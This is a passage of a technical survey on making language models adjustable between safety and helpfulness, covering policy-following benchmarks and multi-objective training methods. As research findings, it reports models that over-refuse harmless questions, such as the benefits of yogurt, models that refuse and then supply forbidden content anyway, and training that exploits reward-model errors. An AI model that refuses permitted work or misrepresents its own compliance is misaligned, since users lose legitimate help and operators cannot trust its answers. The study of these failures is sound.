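| Three-mode model, adhere | 0.523 | 0.230 | 0.377 |
| Three-mode model, constructive | 0.277 | 0.243 | 0.260 |

PACT's lead comes entirely from requests it was supposed to fulfil. It scored lowest of the five on requests where it was supposed to guide the user, but guidance adds little to the CoSA-Score because answers that redirect the user get low helpfulness ratings.

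The test also favoured PACT. The same in-house model generated the test requests and most of the training prompts, and PACT had trained on this format of categories and actions, though not on these categories.

Si and colleagues then trained a version without the explicit steps, which reasoned in the ordinary way and went straight to an answer. Its average fell to 0.234, below even the constructive mode's. On CoSApien, its score fell only from 0.680 to 0.640. The explicit steps therefore matter most when the policy is arbitrary and the model can't guess the right action from common sense. They also let a developer see whether a mistake came from the wrong category, the wrong action or an answer that didn't carry out the action. But they make every answer longer, and a misclassified request leads to the wrong action even if the model does everything else correctly.

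### Near parity on CoSApien

On CoSApien, PACT had almost no advantage:

| Model | Permitted requests | Harmless requests | Forbidden requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-mode model, constructive | 0.887 | 0.888 | **0.281** | **0.685** |
| PACT | 0.959 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.680 |
| gpt-oss-120b | **0.974** | **0.969** | 0.000 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.847 | 0.917 | 0.025 | 0.596 |

The best result on permitted and harmless requests came from gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training for written policies. It trails on average only because it scored zero on forbidden requests, where a correct refusal also scores zero.

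A capable general model may therefore need no special training to follow a sensible policy from a plausible business. In 2024, by contrast, prompting failed on the models that Zhang and colleagues tried, though different graders scored the two sets of results. The constructive mode's average also shows how little CoSApien requires of a model, since that mode doesn't adapt to each topic at all. So CoSApien can't show whether a model would follow a policy that conflicts with its default behavior.

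### Permissions and prohibitions in newer tests

Researchers still disagree about how far an operator can rely on a written policy. *MOSAIC*, which trains control tokens instead, calls natural-language instructions weak. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, found that such instructions work well for single requests. They generated 300 policies for companies in 30 industries and asked six models for things that the policies forbade. GPT-4o clearly broke the policy in 9.6% of answers when the prompt left it out, and in 0.2% when the prompt included it. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 19.0% to 1.0%. No model exceeded 4% with the policy in the prompt, but all became much less reliable in long conversations with a determined adversary.

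Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a far more pessimistic conclusion in *COMPASS*. They wrote policies for eight imaginary organizations, including a car maker that forbids any mention of its competitors. Seven models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, correctly handled at least 97% of plainly permitted requests, but only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden ones. GPT-5 did worst on the forbidden requests.

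Much of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. Choi and colleagues counted an answer to a forbidden request as correct only if it explicitly refused and broke no rule. If a customer asks the car maker's chatbot about a rival's car and the chatbot talks about its own company's cars instead, the answer counts as a failure even though it breaks no rule. Varshney and colleagues counted only clear violations as failures. But scoring can't explain all of the disagreement. Choi and colleagues also tested disguised forbidden requests and read the answers that failed. In 62% of GPT-5's failures, the model refused and then supplied the forbidden content anyway, and in another 33% it simply complied.

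Firmer wording in the system prompt hardly helped. A small model that screened requests in advance caught about 97% of the plainly forbidden ones, but it also blocked most permitted requests that looked suspicious. With the screen, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these permitted requests fell from 93% to 37%.

Fine-tuning was more promising. Choi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the policies of seven organizations and tested them on the eighth, a telecom company. Correct refusals of disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss on permitted requests. The test covered only one company, but the result supports the central idea of CoSAlign and PACT, that a model can learn to follow policies in general and apply that skill to a new one.

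### Several rules in one request

Even a model that follows each rule separately may fail when several apply at once. For example, a food company might let its chatbot describe products but forbid it to give personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks what to have for lunch, the chatbot should describe the products without giving medical advice. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on requests like this, with the policy in the system prompt. They also tested five of the models on each rule alone, and those five made errors on only 2.4% to 4.2% of the questions. When several rules applied, error rates for the nine models ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

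Liu and colleagues chose requests that were likely to expose failures, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. When a language model wrote test requests from the policies without trying to expose failures, the error rate for the two models they tried was only 4%. But 47.6% of 1,000 real conversations with company chatbots involved more than one policy, and errors were about three times as frequent in those. The judge model also missed 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rates on the difficult requests are probably higher.

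Most models had the most trouble with requests where the chatbot had to check something before giving out information. Models often gave the information first. A list of permitted and forbidden topics can't correct this because it doesn't set the order of steps, but a procedure like PACT's might, if one of its steps were to check what the user must provide.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Reasoning over Boundaries* that such a procedure can help without training. They tested 33 models on 103 written rules in five settings, such as stories for children and travel planning. An answer scored zero if it broke any safety rule. Otherwise it scored between 0.3 and 1, depending on how many of the non-safety rules it followed. GPT-5-chat averaged 82.1%, but most models scored below 65%. The researchers then had Qwen3-14B work towards the non-safety rules first, revise its plan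 for safety, and finally check it against all the rules. Its score rose from 51.0% to 62.9%.

Some of PACT's advantage may therefore come from the order of its reasoning steps, and an operator could ask a general model to follow the same steps. To test this directly, researchers could give gpt-oss-120b PACT's procedure as written instructions and compare its results with PACT's on the randomly assigned actions.

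## Settings that weigh one goal against another

For an operator who wants slightly more caution overall, numbers work better than a written policy. Several research groups have trained models to take a number for each goal as input, at first a target level and more recently a preference weight.

### Early methods with target levels

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model to adjust its answers to a line of scores such as `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`, with each quality scored from 0 to 9. Contributors to Open Assistant, a public dataset, had already rated its answers on 13 qualities. Dong and colleagues trained a second model to predict the ratings for seven of these, then used it to score 348,600 conversations from Anthropic's dataset, which has human comparisons but no ratings. They trained the chat model on all of this data by supervised fine-tuning, with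 the scores in its input. The chat model then wrote new answers at the highest quality setting, the second model scored them, and the researchers trained the chat model on those too.

SteerLM needed no new human labels because it used existing ratings from Open Assistant's contributors. But a developer who wants to control a quality those contributors never rated would have to collect ratings for it.

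The main test of SteerLM reveals little about control because it used only one setting, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0. GPT-4 gave the larger SteerLM model 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's score on the test's 80 prompts. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original method makes the answers match the requested scores. Its revised version samples several answers and trains the model towards the probabilities that a reward model implies for those scores. In a replication, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that a SteerLM model moved far from its starting point and had very high perplexity. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the format, fine-tuning a model on lists of attributes and levels as a baseline.

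*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used tokens such as `<Helpfulness:5>`. GPT-4 supplied most of the scores, rating helpfulness and honesty on a scale and marking answers to 3,000 harmful requests as harmful or harmless. The safety data also included Anthropic's existing human comparisons. The researchers picked 830 jailbreak prompts by hand, but nobody wrote or rated answers for the new training, so this method also needed no new human labels.

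After supervised fine-tuning with the tokens, they ranked answers by a score that depends on the request:

$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if a token sets goal } i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's rating for goal $i$, $c_i$ is the requested level, and $\omega_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are constants. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer with the higher $R$. If the request has no token for a goal, a higher rating for that goal is always better. A user can therefore set only harmlessness and still expect the most helpful answer available, whereas Tuan and colleagues' model takes a target for both goals.

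GPT-4 scored the resulting Mistral-7B models from 1 to 10, with one goal set at a time:

| Training | Helpfulness at level 1 | At level 3 | At level 5 | Harmlessness at the low level | At the high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning with tokens | 4.48 | 6.11 | 6.63 | 5.10 | 6.30 |
| The same, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 7.50 | 7.20 |
| The same, then DPO with tokens | 1.29 | 5.33 | 6.92 | 1.56 | 7.64 |

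Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control that fine-tuning had created, much as it did in Gallego's experiments with two system prompts. DPO with tokens widened the range, but mostly by making answers worse at the low levels, and few people want answers that score 1.29 for helpfulness.

Guo and colleagues report an average score of 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 6.38 for ordinary DPO. But they changed the token for each test, requesting helpfulness on the helpfulness test and harmlessness on the jailbreak test. With the same token on every test, the average was between 5.92 and 6.71. An operator who can't tell in advance which requests are dangerous should expect scores closer to these.

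### Relabelling existing answers with reward scores

In *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) took all their scores from existing reward models, so the method needs no new human labels. They scored the answers in an existing dataset, rescaled each reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrote the scores into the prompt to one decimal place. They then trained the model on these prompts and answers with supervised fine-tuning. RiC is close to Tuan and colleagues' conditional language modelling, except that it uses answers from a dataset instead of the model's own.

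RiC's users state preference weights, which a formula turns into target scores. For $N$ goals, a goal with weight $w_i$ gets the target

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + \min(1,\, N w_i)\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min})$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. With two goals, this gives:

| Weights for safety and helpfulness | Safety requested | Helpfulness requested |
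|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Highest | Highest |
| 80% and 20% | Highest | 40% of the way from lowest to highest |
| 100% and 0% | Highest | Lowest |

The first row makes sense, since someone who values both goals equally wants as much of each as possible. A simpler formula that sets each target in proportion to its weight would set mediocre targets for both. The last row makes less sense. Someone who gives helpfulness no weight doesn't care how helpful the answer is, but RiC turns this into a request for the least helpful answer.

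### Copying scores and finding better answers

Fine-tuning on scored answers teaches a model to imitate the answers that already have the requested scores. If $p_D$ is the distribution of answers in the training data, the loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x, R) = p_D\big(y \mid x,\; r(x,y)=R\big)$$

If no training answer to a request is both very safe and very helpful, the right-hand side is undefined for that request, and the model has to extrapolate from lower scores. This is a problem with Anthropic's dataset. Yang and colleagues found that its scores cluster in the middle, with few answers near the best trade-offs.

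The method therefore adds a second stage. The model writes new answers to prompts that request the highest score on every goal except one, and a random score on that one. A filter keeps the answers that reach the 70th percentile on at least one reward, and the model trains on those. This adds better examples, but the model still only imitates answers that passed the filter, and a bare refusal could pass on its safety score alone.

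Online reinforcement learning uses the scores differently. The model writes answers throughout training, and each update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $b$ is the score the model usually gets. Answers that beat it become more likely and the others less likely. As the model improves, $b$ rises, and the next answers have to beat a higher score. The model can thus reach scores that no answer in the original data had. It can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

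### What a weighted sum rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, and the simplest way to get one from two goals is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum:

$$r_w(x,y) = w\,r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y)$$

In multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), a developer trains a separate model for each value of $w$. To make one adjustable model, the developer instead draws a different $w$ for each prompt and includes it in the input.

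However, the results don't split in the same proportion as the weights. In an example from He and colleagues, a simulated fisherman can fish or gather wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so 200 attempts bring in about 100 items in total. With 60% of the weight on wood, 100 pieces of wood are worth 60 points, an even split is worth 50, and 100 fish are worth 40, so the best plan is to gather only wood. Every weight on wood above 50% gives the same result, so users can't request a mixture by adjusting the weight.

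The KL penalty keeps a language model close to the reference model, so the best model changes gradually with $w$. But maximizing a weighted sum can still miss good compromises. Suppose a full but dangerous answer scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and a careful partial answer scores 0.45 on both. At any weight, either the dangerous answer or the refusal has a weighted score of at least 0.5, so the partial answer never scores highest. A model that refuses half the time and answers dangerously the other half averages 0.5 on both goals, which looks better on a plot of average scores, but someone who sets both weights to 50% almost certainly wants the partial answer.

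Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) that weighted sums also cause problems within a single training update. When two goals conflict, an update along their weighted sum can improve one and worsen the other, even when a different update would have improved both. Their method corrects the update in favour of the goal that would be worsened, but limits the correction by the weight the user gave that goal. It improved the trade-off between goals on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. However, the weights are fixed for each training run, so changing the balance requires a new run.

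### MOC and its penalty

He and colleagues published multi-objective control (MOC) in April 2026. It trains one model with PPO on eleven pairs of weights, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0, and puts the weights before the prompt as numbers. The training goal has two parts. Let $p = (w, 1-w)$ be the preference vector, $J$ the PPO objectives for the two rewards, and $R$ the two reward scores:

$$\max_\theta\; c_1\, p^\top J \;-\; c_2 \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],\, p) - \phi\big)$$

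The first part is the weighted sum. The second is a penalty that applies when the mean squared error (MSE) between the average scores and the preference vector exceeds a threshold $\phi$, which He and colleagues set to 0.1. The penalty is meant to keep the model's scores close to the requested weights, so that one goal doesn't take over as in the fishing example.

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ add up to 1 and change during training. If $g_1$ is the direction that raises the weighted sum fastest and $g_2$ the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, MOC chooses

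$$\min_{c_1 + c_2 = 1,\;\, c_1, c_2 \ge 0} \big\|c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2\big\|^2$$

Suppose the network had only two weights, with $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. An equal mixture is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which reduces the penalty but lowers the weighted sum. The shortest combination is $0.7g_1 + 0.3g_2 = (0.1, 0.3)$, which improves both at the same rate. Computing full gradients in a large model would take too much computation, so He and colleagues use an approximation based on values that PPO already produces. With LoRA, they could train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

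When the penalty reaches zero, $g_2$ is also zero, so the shortest combination puts all the weight on $g_2$. Unless the code handles this case separately, training stops improving the rewards for that setting as soon as the scores are close enough to the preference vector.

### Are weights sensible target scores?

The penalty uses the weights as target scores. The weights have to add up to 1, but a good answer to a harmless question, like the barbecue menu, can score high on both goals.

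He and colleagues rescale each reward before comparing it with the weights:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - r_{\text{mean}}}{2\, r_{\text{std}}} + 1$$

The mean and standard deviation are running figures from training, so a score equal to the running average becomes 1. The weights therefore request the following:

| Weights for safety and helpfulness | Safety target | Helpfulness target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 standard deviation below average | 1 standard deviation below average |
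| 80% and 20% | 0.4 below average | 1.6 below average |
| 100% and 0% | Average | 2 below average |

No setting has a target above the average score for either goal. The formula converts average scores to 1, so a model with average scores on both goals has a squared error of at least 0.25 at every setting. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the penalty pushes the model's scores down.

The penalty can still help, because the gap between the two targets is $2w - 1$, which grows as the safety weight rises. This pulls the settings apart while the weighted sum pushes both scores up. He and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen2.5-7B:

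| Training goal | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | **10.905** | **0.96** |
| Weighted sum only | 6.334 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.869 | 0.02 |

Hypervolume rises with the quality and range of the scores, and Kendall's tau measures whether the settings come out in the right order. The penalty clearly helps when added to the weighted sum, but it produced almost no control on its own, which suggests that the preference vector is a poor target. He and colleagues describe their squared error as an approximation of a measure that compares only the directions of the score and preference vectors. That measure would make more sense here, because scores of 1 and 1 would match equal weights exactly, as would scores of 2 and 2.

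### How well MOC worked

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B, prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Average distance between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | **10.220** | **1.00** | **1.600** |
| RiC | 9.257 | 0.91 | 1.363 |
| MORLHF | 9.047 | **1.00** | 1.110 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.905 | 0.96 | 1.015 |

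MOC covered the widest range and put every setting in the right order. The comparison is slightly unfair to MORLHF, because He and colleagues trained it at only five weights but tested the other methods at eleven, and extra points can raise the hypervolume but never lower it.

They also tried four random groups of weights that hadn't appeared in training. MOC kept a perfect order in all four, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1. The training weights included both extremes, so every new setting lay between two used in training. Control was weaker when humour was added as a third goal. MOC's tau was 0.83 for harmlessness but 0.51 for helpfulness, compared with 0.23 and 0.34 for RiC.

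A model with good average scores can still give strange answers. When asked "Which superpower would you not want?", MOC answered that it wouldn't want to run fast if all the weight was on harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some common superpowers and said goodbye. At equal weights, it asked which superhero the user would rather be. All three responses are safe, but only the first answers the question. The same reward models trained and graded MOC, so the results don't show whether a scorer not used in training would measure the same improvement.

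### Which weights to train on

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced MAESTRO, which uses no target scores. The prompt includes an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the model is trained with PPO, using the sum of the harmlessness and helpfulness scores, weighted by those percentages, as the reward. MAESTRO differs from earlier methods in how it chooses the weights to train on.

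The usual approach draws them from a fixed distribution $p$ and maximizes the average weighted score:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad J_w(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[w^\top r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $r$ is the list of reward scores. An average can hide poor results at a few settings. Suppose 90% of the weights drawn are easy and 10% are hard. A model that scores 1.1 on the easy weights and 0.1 on the hard ones averages 1.00, while a model that scores 1.0 and 0.2 averages 0.92. Training on the average therefore favours the first model, even though the second scores twice as high on the hard weights.

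MAESTRO looks for the model that does best when the weights come from the distribution that suits it least:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

The Dirichlet distribution, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$, produces random weights that add up to 1, and its parameters $\alpha$ determine where they tend to fall. Each round of training has three steps:

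1. The model answers eight prompts with weights from the current distribution. Reward models score the answers, and MAESTRO compares each score with the others in the batch so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate.
2. The distribution shifts towards the weights with the worst results. Each parameter changes by $\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}$, where $\hat g_i$ estimates how much a higher $\alpha_i$ would raise the weighted score and $\eta$ sets the size of the change.
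3. PPO trains the model on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

If training used only the worst weight, it would jump from one weight to another as the model improved. Using a distribution spreads the training over neighbouring weights.

A low score doesn't always mean a setting needs more training. If two goals conflict most at equal weights, even a perfect model will have its lowest weighted score there. Lee and colleagues did find much higher scores at the two extremes than in the middle. A fairer measure would subtract the best possible score at each weight, but finding that score would require training a separate model for every weight, which a single adjustable model avoids.

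### Why no fixed choice suits every pair

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three fixed distributions of weights. With two goals, $\mathrm{Dir}(5,5)$ draws mostly balanced weights, and about 0.2% fall within ten percentage points of either extreme, compared with 20% for $\mathrm{Dir}(1,1)$, which is uniform, and 41% for $\mathrm{Dir}(0.5,0.5)$. On Anthropic's dataset, the balanced distribution was the best of the three when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness. It was the worst when they were humour and helpfulness, because different settings produced similar behaviour.

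The degree of conflict between the goals probably explains this. Lee and colleagues found that the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked 26% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with 38% for humour and helpfulness. When goals conflict strongly, a small change near equal weights changes which answer scores highest, so the model can learn the effect of the weights from balanced settings. If the goals overlap more, the same answer may score highest across the middle range, and the model needs extreme weights to learn the difference. A developer can't easily tell how much the goals conflict before training, and the degree of conflict may change as the model improves.

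MO-ODPO, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, also puts the weights in the prompt and depends on the same choice. The best Dirichlet parameter was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. The model writes two answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. DPO uses only which answer won, so if one answer is better on both goals, changing the weights doesn't change the preference it trains on. When Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, all the settings gave similar results, even after more training. They don't treat this as a failure of the method, because the original experiments fully fine-tuned a larger model and got a wide range of results.

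### MAESTRO's results on harmlessness and helpfulness

The main comparison used Llama-2-7B and BeaverTails, a safety dataset with about 30,000 training prompts. The baselines included Bone Soups, which merges models trained on mixed rewards, and Panacea, which puts the weights into the adapter's layers instead of the prompt. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst weighted score | GPU hours |
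|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **10.590** | **1.320** | **0.760** | **8.95** |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.790 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.603 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO had its largest advantage when each method was compared at its worst setting, which MAESTRO is trained to improve. It also matched or beat MORLHF, which required eleven models and 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours per model. Training MAESTRO for every balance therefore took roughly as many GPU hours as training an ordinary model for one.

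Most of this success probably comes from reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt. On Anthropic's dataset, training on mostly balanced weights gave about as wide a range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness as MAESTRO did, although MAESTRO scored somewhat better across that range. Choosing the weights adaptively mattered much more when the two goals were humour and helpfulness. After training on one pair of goals, the model could also follow weights for the other pair reasonably well without further training.

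Lee and colleagues didn't test MOC, and the hypervolumes in the two papers can't show which method is better because they use different data and reference points. MAESTRO has the stronger evidence from held-out scorers. When new reward models graded the same answers, it stayed ahead on both datasets, while RiC's results collapsed. RiC had apparently overfit to the reward models used in its training, even though it never optimized against them directly as reinforcement learning does.

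The held-out scorers also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward model that Lee and colleagues had used for training. On Anthropic's dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out one gave them low scores. The fault affected every method in the comparison, because changing the weight on a score doesn't correct errors in the score itself.

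## Why the two settings interfere with each other

Separate settings for safety and helpfulness are useful only if an operator can change one without changing the other. They can interfere through a trade-off, where more of one means less of the other, or through entanglement, where the two scores rise and fall together, so a control meant for one changes both.

Dangerous requests create a trade-off between safety and helpfulness because the details that make an answer useful also make it harmful. Touvron and colleagues plotted the safety and helpfulness reward scores for answers in their safety test set. Some safe answers scored high for safety and low for helpfulness, and some unsafe answers did the reverse.

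The refusal that urged a user to contact mental health professionals is an example of entanglement, because the reward models that Tuan and colleagues used in training rated it both extremely safe and extremely helpful. A model trained on such labels can learn to respond to a higher helpfulness setting with more caution.

### How both can occur in the same data

In Tuan and colleagues' self-generated data, safety and helpfulness scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.579, which means that one score accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Their Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.702. The researchers must have computed both correlations before rounding the scores to 0.2 and 1, because the two correlations would be identical if each score had only two values. The rounding therefore didn't cause the scores to correlate.

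A positive correlation across a dataset can hide a trade-off within every prompt, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Detailed | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Risky | Vague | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Harmless | Direct | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless | Full of warnings | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Across all four answers the correlation is 0.71, but within each prompt it is −1. The law of total covariance separates the two effects:

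$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,H\mid X)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid X],\,\mathbb{E}[H\mid X]\big)$$

Here $S$ is the safety score, $H$ the helpfulness score and $X$ the prompt. The first term is the average relationship within a prompt, which is −0.01 in the example. The second comes from differences between prompts and is 0.06, so the total is positive. An operator's setting changes the answer but not the prompt, so control depends on the relationship within prompts, which can't be inferred from the overall correlation of 0.579.

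The choice of comparison made a large difference in a study of agents, models that act through tools. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used 144 simulated tasks, such as changing a patient's medication. Under the benchmark's original helpfulness instructions, the judge model essentially assessed whether the agent had completed the task safely, so Plaut removed every reference to safety. After this change, the safety score accounted for only 1% of the variation in helpfulness across 3,888 runs by 27 models.

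Plaut also trained four models with DPO for safety, helpfulness, one after the other, or both at once. Training that made a model safer generally made it less helpful, and a linear fit accounted for 77% of the variation in these changes. Yet some agents in the training data did well on both, typically by gathering information before they acted. Training on both scores together didn't reproduce this behaviour, possibly because the dataset for the combined training had far fewer usable pairs.

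### The matched and mismatched test

Tuan and colleagues tested their two settings for separate effects on helpfulness. In the matched case, they raised the helpfulness setting and counted how often the helpfulness score rose. In the mismatched case, they raised the safety setting and again counted how often the helpfulness score rose. The result is the difference:

$$\Delta = \Pr[H \text{ rises} \mid \text{helpfulness setting raised}] - \Pr[H \text{ rises} \mid \text{safety setting raised}]$$

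Only ExMATE, the loss that penalizes an answer under the wrong control token, had a positive difference.

The matched rates in the main results were 0.621 for conditional language modelling and 0.639 for reinforcement learning. If this test used the same answers, raising the safety setting must have raised the helpfulness score more than 62% of the time with both methods. A trade-off would have brought that rate below 50%. So on average, entanglement outweighed the trade-off within individual prompts, at least by the reward models' scores.

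ExMATE passed this test, but the result is weaker evidence of separate control than it may seem. If the safety setting had no effect on helpfulness, the mismatched rate would be 50%. ExMATE's matched rate was 65.1%, so it would have passed even with a mismatched rate of 64%. The test also doesn't measure how the helpfulness setting affects safety.

### Scorers that mix the two qualities

Tuan and colleagues suggest that the two settings interfere because the reward models were trained on preference data that already mixed safety with helpfulness. Meta's figures fit this explanation. Its helpfulness reward model was almost as accurate on safety comparisons as its safety reward model, so the helpfulness score partly measures safety too.

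Part of the problem is how "helpful" is defined. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* combines two kinds of helpfulness in one score. Direct help does what the user asked, while indirect help supports the user's wellbeing through a reasoned refusal or a safe alternative. A response needs only one kind to score high, so a caring refusal can count as very helpful. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) told a judge model not to lower a helpfulness score because the content was illegal, unethical or dangerous. Under that definition, the same refusal should score poorly.

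Scorers can also contain a conflict between the two aims. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. They used six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, three random seeds, and three kinds of training data: helpfulness only, harmlessness only, or both. These are the average shares of test items on which the reward models preferred the right answer:

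| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that call for a refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The specialized models had learned little more than a general preference for compliance or refusal, and the mixed models fell between them. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that, of the items at least one specialized model got right, the mixed model got 56.7% right on helpfulness tasks and 62.3% on harmlessness tasks.

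The researchers then picked out the neurons, or individual units of the network, that were most active in each specialized model on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

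The researchers tested whether the shared neurons served the same function for both aims by copying those neurons' activity from each specialized model into the mixed one. They scored a task +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average score on harmlessness tasks was −0.500, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which is good evidence of conflict. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.039, compared with 0.088, a difference too small to be more than weak evidence.

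This conflict may matter less in larger models. On held-out comparisons of the kind each model had trained on, the smallest mixed SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate than its specialized counterparts, while the largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, was about 1 point less accurate. The gap did not shrink steadily with size in GPT-2, but the SmolLM2 result agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that larger reward models handled a mixture well.

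The study doesn't explain why Tuan and colleagues' two scores rose together. It found conflicting aims within a single scorer, while Tuan and colleagues used two separate scorers whose ratings agreed too often. A more direct test would be to rescore their answers with a judge told to ignore safety when rating helpfulness. If the correlation within prompts disappeared, the original scorers would be the likely cause.

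### A model already trained towards both

Tuan and colleagues also suggest that the chat model's earlier training tied the two qualities together. Starting from the base model instead didn't improve control of helpfulness, but the base model learned from the chat model's answers, so any link between the two qualities in those answers remained.

Language models can link two qualities even when fixed formulas score them, as Chang and colleagues found with reading difficulty and formality. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make it more formal. Its output missed the requested result by an average of 0.404 when it was asked to change both qualities in the same direction, and by 0.535 when it was asked to change them in opposite directions. Nothing in the two formulas requires this link, so the model probably learned it from ordinary writing.

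Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the requests. The gap in side effects between the two kinds of request fell from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because side effects rose for the easier requests, which went along with the usual link (from 0.216 to 0.322). Side effects barely fell for requests that went against the link (from 0.330 to 0.317), so the small final gap is not evidence of almost complete separation.

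Activation steering has the same difficulty with warmth and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered Llama 2's 7B chat model away from sycophancy. Its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0. A change of coordinates that gave each trait its own axis raised it to 43.0, still well below where it started. Safety and helpfulness may be easier or harder to separate, but giving each trait its own control evidently doesn't guarantee that adjusting one will leave the other unchanged.

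### Limits set by the prompt

Some combinations of safety and helpfulness may be impossible for a given prompt, whatever the scorer or the training, because no answer to that prompt has both. Huang and colleagues argue that this is the main source of conflict. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each of a set of purely harmful requests. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more didn't improve the distribution. The lack of improvement proves little by itself, since extra samples from the same model should have about the same distribution. A more relevant test is whether the best answer to each request improves with more samples.

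Their training results are more informative. They picked the best safe answer to each prompt and trained a Llama 3 model on these answers together with ordinary helpfulness data. The trained model was harmless more than 99% of the time but won only 53% to 54% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 50% for the starting model. Picking from 64 answers per prompt was no better than picking from 16.

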